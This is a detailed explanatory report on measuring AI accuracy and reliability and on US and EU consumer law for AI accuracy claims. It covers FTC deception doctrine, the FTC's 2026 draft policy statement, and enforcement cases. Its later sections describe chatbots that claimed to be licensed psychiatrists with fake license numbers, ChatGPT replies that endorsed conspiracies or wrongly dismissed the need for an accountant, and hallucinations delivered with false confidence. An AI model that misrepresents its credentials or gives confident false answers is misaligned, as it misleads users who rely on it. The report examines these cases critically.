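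Practical obstacles can also narrow a test. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, ran only selected hacking tests on the Chinese model Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

An outsider normally can't see how many attempts a vendor discarded, what was in the training data or how often real customers get wrong answers. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because those variants answered prompts on a public website. To learn the rest, an evaluator would need the vendor's test records, its training data and a sample of its customers' conversations, with safeguards for privacy.

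Evaluators also differ in who pays them. Taxpayers fund CAISI and AISI. METR, a nonprofit that mainly studies whether AI agents could become dangerous, relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Artificial Analysis is a business that sells subscriptions and custom testing, and its customers include AI companies. Epoch AI depends largely on grants, but OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and received most of its problems. Epoch AI did not disclose this when it launched the benchmark. Readers have reason to ask who paid for a test and who saw the questions beforehand, though none of this shows that any result is wrong.

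### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Even an independent, uncontaminated score is usually an average, and two models with the same average can behave very differently. For example, if two agents each complete 50% of their tasks, one could have a 50% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes the same half and always fails the rest.

| | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
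|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always completes half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A vendor of the first agent could advertise a 94% success rate by counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A customer who needs the same task done correctly every day would care about the last column, where the second agent does far better.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures that separate reliability from average accuracy. They cover four properties:

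- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it still succeeds after small changes to the instructions or conditions
- predictability, or whether its confidence indicates when it will fail
- safety, which includes how much harm its failures cause

The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They published the study in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year. The November test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues does cover those models. Its 16-try score measures consistency and robustness together.

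Predictable failure can be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy. Two agents that each get 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong would both score 90% on a benchmark. If one makes mistakes only on handwritten invoices and flags all of them, staff can check those and trust the rest. If the other makes mistakes at random and without warning, staff have to check all 1,000.

METR's best-known measure has a similar limitation. It is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which an agent's estimated success rate falls to 50%. METR also publishes the length for an 80% success rate, which is much shorter. A customer can't tell from either figure which tasks an agent could complete 99% of the time.

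### What the audits agreed with the White House cover

Regular outside audits of the largest American vendors may begin soon, but for a different purpose. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

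The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The controls concern the capabilities and alignment of models in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems. The listed areas don't include accuracy, calibration or comparisons with human professionals. A company could add these under the phrase "areas like", but it is not obliged to.

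On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

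Desai also warns that customers could mistake a narrow audit for an endorsement of the whole system. A vendor could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had examined its model's safety controls, and some buyers would assume that the auditor had checked the model's answers too. Checking accuracy claims would require a separate audit, in which the auditor would have to run the tests with both the vendor's setup and a standard one, and publish both scores even if the vendor disliked them.

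## When does a false answer or an accuracy claim deceive consumers in law?

In US consumer law, a company deceives its customers if what it tells them, or leaves out, is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC (1983) explained this test in a letter to Congress known as the Deception Statement. It has three elements:

- There is a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
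- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that an advertisement misled anyone, and the company's motive is irrelevant. The FTC also doesn't have to show that most customers would be misled, because misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

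Sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding, though. The FTC says a bakery may sell Danish pastry under that name even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. The FTC also judges an ad aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and an ad aimed at terminally ill people by how it would affect them. A claim about a medical model could therefore deceive patients reading it in an app even if it wouldn't deceive radiologists reading it in a journal.

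### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

An express claim states something directly, such as "our model answers 95% of tax questions correctly". The FTC presumes express claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things customers don't care about.

An implied claim is one that readers infer. The label on Listerine mouthwash once stated that the product killed germs by the million and mentioned colds and sore throats right afterward. The FTC found that the two statements together implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. When the implied meaning isn't clear from the ad itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the ad that way. Selling a product also implies that it is fit for its purpose, so staying silent about a serious defect can be deceptive.

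Puffery is exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue it. In a 1972 decision, the agency described it as a claim that nobody would expect to be documented. But context can turn praise into a factual claim. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made it more believable that the antenna was better than others.

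An advertiser must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so an ad without such grounds gives a false impression even if the claim later turns out to be true. Under a separate FTC policy from 1984, a company that advertises that it has a particular kind of evidence, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that evidence.

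### Applying the test to claims about AI

"Calibrated" is a technical term, so its legal meaning depends on who reads it. A software developer may take it to mean a low calibration error, but a member of the public is more likely to think the model sounds sure only when it is right.

An ad for a model could be deceptive even if the model passes the statistical test. The imaginary model that always gives 62.5% confidence would pass, but its confidence can't show which answers to check. A buyer who expected it to do so would have been misled about the feature's main use.

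"Reliable" is vaguer, and "your reliable assistant" is probably puffery when it stands alone. "Reliable legal citations" is closer to a factual claim, because it implies that errors are rare enough for legal work. The vendor would need evidence from legal work to support it.

In an older case, the FTC found it material that a remedy for tiredness helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from an iron deficiency. A vendor that promotes a model for medical advice could face a similar argument if the model does well only when given complete case descriptions, like those in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

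"Expert-level" can be either puffery or a factual claim. Nobody takes OpenAI's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" literally, but some reasonable buyers may still conclude that GPT-5 does expert work as well as an expert. The slogan is more likely to convey this if it appears beside exam scores, much as "electronic miracle" reinforced the claims around it. The FTC would have to show, probably with a survey, that a significant minority of reasonable consumers understood the slogan as a factual claim. In that case, OpenAI would have needed evidence for the claim, which GPT-5's results in the company's own GDPval study did not provide.

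A numerical accuracy figure is the easiest claim to test. It is express, the FTC presumes it is material, and a buyer would assume the vendor had measured it. A correct figure can still mislead if people misunderstand what it counts. By OpenAI's figures, an ad that called GPT-5.2 Thinking "99% accurate" would be true of the individual claims the model makes. But the ad would also convey something false if enough customers took it to mean that 99% of responses were free of major errors, because only about 94% were.

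Fine print might not correct a misleading claim. Litton Industries, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians under a headline that gave the wrong impression of who had taken part. Litton disclosed in small type that the survey covered only agencies it had authorized, but the FTC found this inadequate. A claim that a model ranks in "the top 10% of test takers" raises a similar problem if most of those test takers had already failed the exam.

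A single false answer usually isn't deceptive advertising. If a chatbot invents someone's birthday, it misinforms the user about that person, not about the product. One wrong answer also doesn't disprove a claim that the model is right 95% of the time. But if a company's chatbot misinforms a customer about the company's own service, such as by giving the wrong price or wrongly promising a refund, the answer is part of the sale, and the FTC could probably treat it like a false statement by a salesperson.

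### Are hallucinations deception?

CAIDP's 2023 complaint went further, arguing that regulators should understand hallucinations in general as deception. The legal test supports part of this argument. CAIDP did not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, because intent is irrelevant. The FTC also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew that customers needed the information to evaluate its product, and OpenAI knew that GPT-4 sometimes stated falsehoods convincingly.

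Evidence also suggests that people rely on the answers. The FTC now cites a news report that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI output without checking it. The agency had earlier warned that many chatbots use confident language even when the answer may be fictional, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much, according to Mondaq's *FTC Warns Companies About Generative AI*.

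CAIDP's difficulty is that a chatbot's output is different from a claim about the chatbot. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that disagreement with a particular response doesn't ordinarily establish a violation. Otherwise, the FTC would have to rule on the truth of a potentially vast number of answers. OpenAI also knew that some of GPT-4's answers would be false, but not which ones. An encyclopedia publisher is in a similar position, and selling an encyclopedia with a few errors isn't normally deceptive.

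CAIDP could have used the Deception Statement to get around this difficulty. The statement quotes a 1964 FTC rule on cigarettes, which recognized that the "nature, appearance, or intended use of a product" can create a false impression that the seller has to correct. The FTC also lists selling "systematically defective products" without adequate disclosure among the practices it has found deceptive. A chatbot writes true and false statements in the same assured tone, so people may trust both equally. The deception would then be about how far people can trust the product, and the hallucinations would be evidence of it.

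Whether this argument succeeds depends on what consumers expect. Suppose 10% of a model's confident answers are wrong. The product misleads consumers about its quality if they believe that only 2% are wrong, but not if they expect 10%, even though the false answers are the same in both cases. The FTC would therefore need to know both the error rate in ordinary use and the rate consumers expect. CAIDP relied mainly on OpenAI's own warnings, which established neither rate.

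Those warnings also help the vendors. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that "accuracy will never reach 100%" and the warning in Anthropic's consumer terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate". A customer who has read and understood such a warning can't easily claim to have expected perfection, though many customers may never see it. CAIDP goes too far when it treats hallucination in general as deception, since that would make almost any source that is sometimes wrong deceptive. The narrower argument, that a vendor let customers greatly overestimate its model's accuracy, fits the law much better.

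### The FTC's 2026 proposal

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deception to companies that deliberately make their models' answers worse for reasons they don't disclose. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement as part of an effort to limit state AI laws. The commissioners voted 2–0 to request comments on the draft (FTC, 2026). They released it on July 1, 2026, and the comment period ended on July 31.

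In its draft, the FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, directly and indirectly, that their systems aim to give the best output possible with the available technology and resources. Consumers therefore don't expect a company to design a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective", the test quoted in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). A company that does so without telling them may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

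This implied claim is about what a system aims to do, not how often it succeeds. A developer that honestly tried to do better could satisfy it with a model that is wrong half the time, and even a very accurate model could violate it on one politically sensitive topic. The FTC therefore treats hallucinations separately. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's view is that hallucinations caused by technical limits don't violate Section 5 by themselves, but a company may violate it by misrepresenting how likely or frequent they are.

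CAIDP's broad argument would fail under this approach. But the FTC would still allow a case against a vendor that advertised "nearly zero" hallucinations without evidence, which is the kind of case that matters most for accuracy claims.

Steering is harder to separate from technical limits than the FTC suggests. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that hallucination rates depend partly on where developers set the threshold between guessing and admitting uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the share of wrong answers more than tripled when the model was instructed to always guess. The model was the same with and without the instruction, so technical limits can't explain the difference.

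Suppose a vendor made its model guess more often to improve its rank on an accuracy leaderboard, and didn't tell its customers. The extra errors would be hallucinations, but they would also come from a hidden objective that conflicts with what many users want. Under the FTC's reasoning, this could count as undisclosed steering. It could also count as an ordinary design choice, since guessing also produces some extra right answers. The published summaries of the draft don't make clear which view the FTC would take.

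A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives prominently enough to change what customers expect. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the US Constitution doesn't protect.

The proposal is also meant to discourage state regulation. Colorado's AI law can make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. The FTC argues that a developer might distort its model's answers to avoid this liability, and that obeying state law would not excuse deceiving consumers. It adds that federal law may override a state law that requires such deception. EPIC objects in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that complying with these laws isn't deceptive and that only Congress can override them. A company could also comply with both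 state and federal law by following the state law and telling its customers how this affects the answers.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the FTC's draft with its earlier AI work, which had largely focused on deceptive claims about what products could do. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Such a statement describes how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, and a court could disagree. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026.

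### Did the companies promise the best possible answer?

Groups with very different politics objected to the FTC's draft policy statement, and several questioned whether AI companies had made the promise that the FTC attributes to them. The lawyer Bilal Sayyed made the most detailed case in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion" are puffery because they contain nothing that a test could prove false, and that the FTC combined lines from several companies into a single promise by the whole industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, commented that regulators should be cautious about deciding what makes a model accurate.

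The objection is convincing for "thinking partner" but weaker for some other lines in the draft. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the FTC also cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". "Accurate" at least describes a property that customers care about and researchers can measure, but it doesn't promise a particular error rate, let alone the best possible answer to every question.

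Sayyed also disputes the evidence about consumers. That people rarely check AI output shows that they rely on it, but not what they believe it was trained to do. They might expect a developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC concedes in the draft that systems will often pursue several objectives at once. The matter could be settled by surveying customers on what they think a model is designed to do and whether a hidden objective would change their choice of product. The FTC could also use its power to demand information from companies about what they promise and whether they secretly steer their models. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main evidence of secret steering is one news report about an employee's remarks.

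Another part of the Deception Statement could make the FTC more cautious. The agency looks closely before bringing a case about an inexpensive product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller that misleads customers would soon lose them. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description but accepts that some answers are harder to judge than others. For factual accuracy, that exception may matter more than the rule. A user can see whether an email reads well, but someone who asks for an obscure date usually doesn't know it and so can't easily tell whether the answer is right.

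### What counts as "accurate"?

The FTC doesn't define accuracy in the draft. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that individual facts can be accurate or inaccurate, but that there is no clear way to apply accuracy to a language model's behavior as a whole. Many requests have no single correct answer. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin D. Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. The FTC's test requires proof that an answer is worse than the others, which would be hard to provide here.

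The EFF is right about requests like this one, but it overstates the point if it means that accuracy applies only to single facts. A benchmark with known answers measures a model's accuracy on those questions, and OpenAI has measured the share of incorrect claims in real ChatGPT traffic. Neither figure covers everything the model does, but a vendor can make a precise claim about either, and others can check it.

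Sayyed similarly proposes that the FTC apply its theory only to things it can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a rule the company had announced. The theory would not cover advice, creative writing or contested judgments. ZwillGen thinks the FTC doesn't need a new standard, because it can already ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company has evidence for those claims. For claims of accuracy, calibration or human-level performance, these questions would work better than asking whether every answer was the best one possible.

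### Political bias and free speech

Critics also argue that the FTC would apply its policy to one side of politics. The FTC's examples of harmful steering include "equity", the correction of historical injustices and "left-wing ideology". Safety refusals can also keep users from getting what they asked for, but Sayyed notes that the FTC exempts some refusals without explaining why customers would expect them. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, call the policy viewpoint discrimination, meaning the government would punish companies for expressing some opinions and not others. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group, describes the policy's origins as partisan and wants the FTC to withdraw it.

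FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson presented the request for comments as a way to learn about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". A neutral rule would cover any hidden objective that makes answers worse, including flattering users, promoting the vendor's own products or pleasing the government in power. The draft's reasoning could cover all of these, so the bias is more in its examples and exemptions than in its basic idea.

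Some of the examples may also be wrong about accuracy. ZwillGen points to early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men but worse on women and people with darker skin. Correcting that bias made the systems more accurate overall. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise rejects the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Reducing bias could sometimes do so, for example if a developer changed correct facts to make groups look more equal. Telling these cases apart requires testing rather than a general presumption against "equity".

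The free speech objection depends on whether the FTC is judging an advertisement or an answer. The First Amendment gives advertising less protection than other speech, and the government may ban false advertising. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, accepts that the FTC has long policed advertising but argues that the draft doesn't explain how the agency could apply that power to a model's design. ICLE compares chatbot answers with search results, which several federal courts have treated as protected expression.

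The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether choices made in training a model receive the same protection. It has held that a social media company's choices about which posts to show are a form of expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question in that case. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably argue that it is acting only against misleading statements to customers. That argument would be good in a case about an advertised accuracy rate, but less convincing if the agency had to decide whether a model's account of history was ideological in order to show that customers had been misled.

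### How European Union law compares

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national authorities and courts enforce, similarly bans misleading marketing. Marketing is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to lead them to a decision they would not have made without it. Correct information can be misleading too if its overall presentation deceives. A true percentile with an unexpected comparison group could therefore count as misleading under EU law too.

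The directive also allows exaggeration that advertisers don't mean literally, much like the American rule on puffery. Courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. American law requires evidence only from companies that choose to make a claim, but these providers must state a figure even if they don't want to advertise one. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028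 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it important questions, so most accuracy claims in AI advertising fall outside this duty. And the instructions are for the business that uses the system, so a bank would learn how accurate its lending software is, but a loan applicant might never see the figure.

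## Which accuracy claims have led to legal action?

Legal action has been easiest against companies that advertised a specific result without suitable evidence. In 2024 and 2025, three companies selling AI products for particular jobs settled with the FTC or a state. In 2026, two states sued over broader or less direct claims about general-purpose chatbots. The table lists claims from precise figures to general praise, and ends with a claim about a chatbot that appeared in its own output.

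| Company | Claim | Who acted | Outcome or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | FTC | Order without a payment, 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | Texas | Five-year agreement without a payment, 2024 |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | FTC | Order and $193,000, 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT can help with almost anything | Florida | Lawsuit filed June 2026 |
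| Character.AI | A chatbot is a licensed psychiatrist | Pennsylvania | Lawsuit filed May 2026 |

### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold software that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 unlimited use cost $49 a month. The FTC noted that such tools' mistakes can hurt people other than the customer, such as a student wrongly accused of cheating.

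Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from a student project's results on academic text, according to the FTC's complaint of August 2025. Students in Norway had built the detector's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company never tested the detector on such text, though it advertised that the model was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

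The students had also published results for non-academic text. At best, the model classified 74.5% of a mix of human and AI-written texts correctly, but it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written ones. The FTC did not distinguish between these two measures when it announced the case in April 2025 and gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. Its complaint compares the detector with a coin toss, which is fair only for AI-written text, because a coin would also flag half of the human-written texts.

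The distinction matters to anyone whose writing the detector might flag. If the two figures come from the same test, and half of the texts in it were AI-written, the detector classified about 96% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). If a school used it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would catch about 53 of those. It would also flag about 38 of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, so roughly two in five flagged essays would be students' own work.

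Yet the detector's overall accuracy in this example is about 92%, because most of the essays are human-written and it labels most of those correctly. A program that labeled every essay human-written would score 90%. A vendor could therefore raise its advertised accuracy by testing the same detector on a mix with fewer AI-written texts.

Workado presented false alarms as a strength, claiming on its website that its detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

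The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, which would let customers see whether a figure came from tests on research abstracts or on text like their own. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) mentions neither a payment nor an admission of wrongdoing.

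### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI tools that help hospitals with medical documentation. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 (the same figure). In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company and said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and could have deceived the hospitals that used its tools.

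A rate this low is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do it faster, but any severe errors it missed would make the rate look lower than it was.

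A hospital would also need to know how Pieces defined "severe" and whether the error rate was per statement or per summary. If one statement in 100,000 has a severe error and each summary contains 20 statements, up to one summary in 5,000 would contain a severe error, which is 20 times the advertised figure. A narrow definition of "severe" could leave out mistakes that a doctor would want to know about.

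Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, without admitting wrongdoing, and stressed that this was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

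The settlement therefore doesn't establish the real error rate. Paxton called the figures only "likely" inaccurate, while the FTC could cite a measurement that contradicted Workado's claim. The Texas case shows that a state may challenge an accuracy figure even when the customers are hospitals, which have more expertise than ordinary consumers.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service for consumer and legal problems, at one point for $36 every two months. It called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and advertised that customers could use it to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its chief executive said the company aimed to replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. Its website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that described the service's abilities as "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The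 quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece, published in a section of the newspaper's website for young people's work.

The FTC treated DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" campaign as a claim that the service worked like a human lawyer, including by applying the relevant law to a customer's facts. The phrase "robot lawyer" contains no number and might pass as puffery on its own, but DoNotPay also made specific promises. It offered "ironclad" demand letters based on the customer's situation, along with contracts, court forms and scripts for hearings. It also claimed to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of state and federal law using only the owner's email address.

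The FTC's complaint described a product that did much less. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings whatever the customer wrote. The service produced a half-page letter that repeated the phrase, demanded money and warned that a lawsuit could be expensive.

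DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features performed like a lawyer. It hadn't hired any lawyers to check the features' quality and accuracy, and its employees had not tested most of them. Part of the service used ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, and none of its technology had been trained on a complete and current collection of US law. A good bar exam score by the underlying model would not have replaced the missing tests, because customers were buying letters and court forms.

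DoNotPay also had warning about its slogan, "world's first robot lawyer". California's state bar, which licenses lawyers, opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later the chief executive promised to stop using the phrase. In June 2023, after the bar ordered it to stop, the company said it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC still found it in Apple's and Google's app stores in November 2023.

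In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to finalize its order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The payment was modest for a service sold nationwide, equal to about 5,400 two-month subscriptions at $36 each. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it agreed that the facts in the complaint would count as true if the FTC had to sue for the money.

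The restriction on future claims matters more than the money. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay may not advertise that a service performs like a professional unless it has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The rule covers law, accounting, medicine, computer services, translation and scientific research, and it applies for 20 years.

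The order binds only DoNotPay, but it suggests what evidence the FTC expects behind a claim to match a professional. OpenAI's GDPval study, which used blind grading by experienced professionals, comes much closer to this standard than a simulated bar exam, but it would support claims only about the kinds of tasks it included.

### What Florida says OpenAI promised

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Most of the complaint concerns violence, suicide, children and privacy, but in two sections the state argues that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as reliable when it is not. The suit relies on a state law that defines deception almost exactly as the FTC does. A deliberate violation can cost a company up to $10,000, and a violation also counts as deliberate if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

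The complaint describes advertisements that show ordinary people relying on ChatGPT:

- A family with a 2,000-acre farm uses it to record harvests, map where to plant seed, diagnose problems with crops and keep business records.
- A family tamale business uses it for programming, pricing, mechanical repairs, staff issues and advice on public speaking.
- Other advertisements show it creating recipes, helping to fix cars and drawing up self-care plans.
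- Posts on social media present it as a way to manage one's healthcare.

Florida also quotes OpenAI's written descriptions. In a July 2025 blog post, OpenAI said ChatGPT agent could rearrange meetings, update spreadsheets, book trips and find medical or other specialists. On a help page, the company promised research reports with citations. According to Florida, the advertisements never disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

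These passages mostly make claims about what ChatGPT can do, not how often it does so correctly. "Reliability" and "trustworthiness" are Florida's words for what the farming campaign promotes. The state therefore depends on an implied claim, which requires that people who see a farmer run a business with ChatGPT conclude that its answers are good enough for that. This is plausible, since few farmers would want a tool that often misidentified crop diseases. A survey could show whether people who saw the advertisements drew that conclusion.

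Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, even though the company knew that it often gives inaccurate information. The gap between ability and reliability also weakens this charge, because a model can carry out complex tasks and still often be inaccurate. OpenAI's own research agents, for example, finish some long tasks without help and fail at others. The stronger argument is that OpenAI showed only the successes and so led customers to expect too few failures.

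### Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable

Florida calls ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" and begins its evidence with the European study of AI answers about the news. The state claims that around 45% of questions about world events "produce errors and misrepresent news content". This wording resembles the headline of the BBC press release that Florida cites, but it overstates the study's finding, because the 45% also includes responses with other problems, such as poor sourcing.

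The figure also covers four products, and a lawsuit about ChatGPT should use ChatGPT's own result. Gemini's rate of 76% was more than double that of any other assistant, so ChatGPT's must have been below 38%.

Florida also misdescribes the medical trial, which scored the participants' conclusions rather than the models' diagnoses. An accurate summary would have been more damaging in one respect, because people who used a model did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. But it would also have had to mention how well the models did alone. A company that promotes its product for healthcare could still have a duty to warn customers that people using a model may do worse than the model does alone.

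Florida's other evidence shows that errors happen but not how often:

- **Conversations with ChatGPT.** The *Washington Post* analyzed 47,000 of them. Florida quotes three replies that endorse conspiracy theories, including one about school shootings. Three striking examples from so many conversations give no indication of the error rate.
- **Court filings.** A Florida appeals judge reported that filings with AI misuse had increased over time. This could happen even if the models were improving, because more lawyers may be using them. It also shows that trained professionals sometimes fail to check the output.
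- **Tax advice.** A CNBC reporter asked ChatGPT for help with taxes and received incorrect advice, along with the assurance "You do NOT need a CPA", meaning a licensed accountant. Florida concludes that ChatGPT has "utterly failed" to meet basic accounting standards. One reporter's experience can't support that, and in Mercor's study GPT-5 outscored the average licensed accountant.

Florida's complaint doesn't rebut the most testable claim it quotes, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance on data science tasks. None of the evidence in its section on unreliability concerns data science. Florida also quotes Altman's phrase "team of Ph.D. level experts" without mentioning GDPval, where GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with professionals.

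Better evidence was also available for the broader argument. According to OpenAI's system card, 11.6% of responses from the fast version of GPT-5 had a major factual error. This is much lower than 45%, but OpenAI would find it harder to dispute because the figure is its own and describes ordinary use of the right product. Florida would still have to show that customers expected a much lower error rate.

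Florida's case is also harder than the FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay because OpenAI does test its models, so Florida can't simply argue that the company had no evidence. It has to show that the advertisements gave a particular impression and that the product falls short of it. The lawsuit also covers child safety and violence, and a settlement or verdict on those issues could end it without a decision on whether the claims about ChatGPT's abilities were deceptive.

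### A chatbot that claimed a medical license

In Pennsylvania's case, the alleged misrepresentation came from the chatbot itself. Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, most of which other users designed. It has more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026). A state investigator opened an account and found a character named Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026).

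Pennsylvania sued Character.AI after finding that several of its characters claimed to be licensed medical professionals and offered to discuss users' mental health symptoms. One said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the lawsuit the first of its kind that a US governor had announced. The administration asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

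Pennsylvania sued on May 1, 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which bans unlicensed people and companies from practicing medicine or presenting themselves as licensed. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a provision under which the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. Deception is still central to the state's argument. Pennsylvania says the chatbots lead users to think they are getting medical advice from a licensed professional (Levy, 2026).

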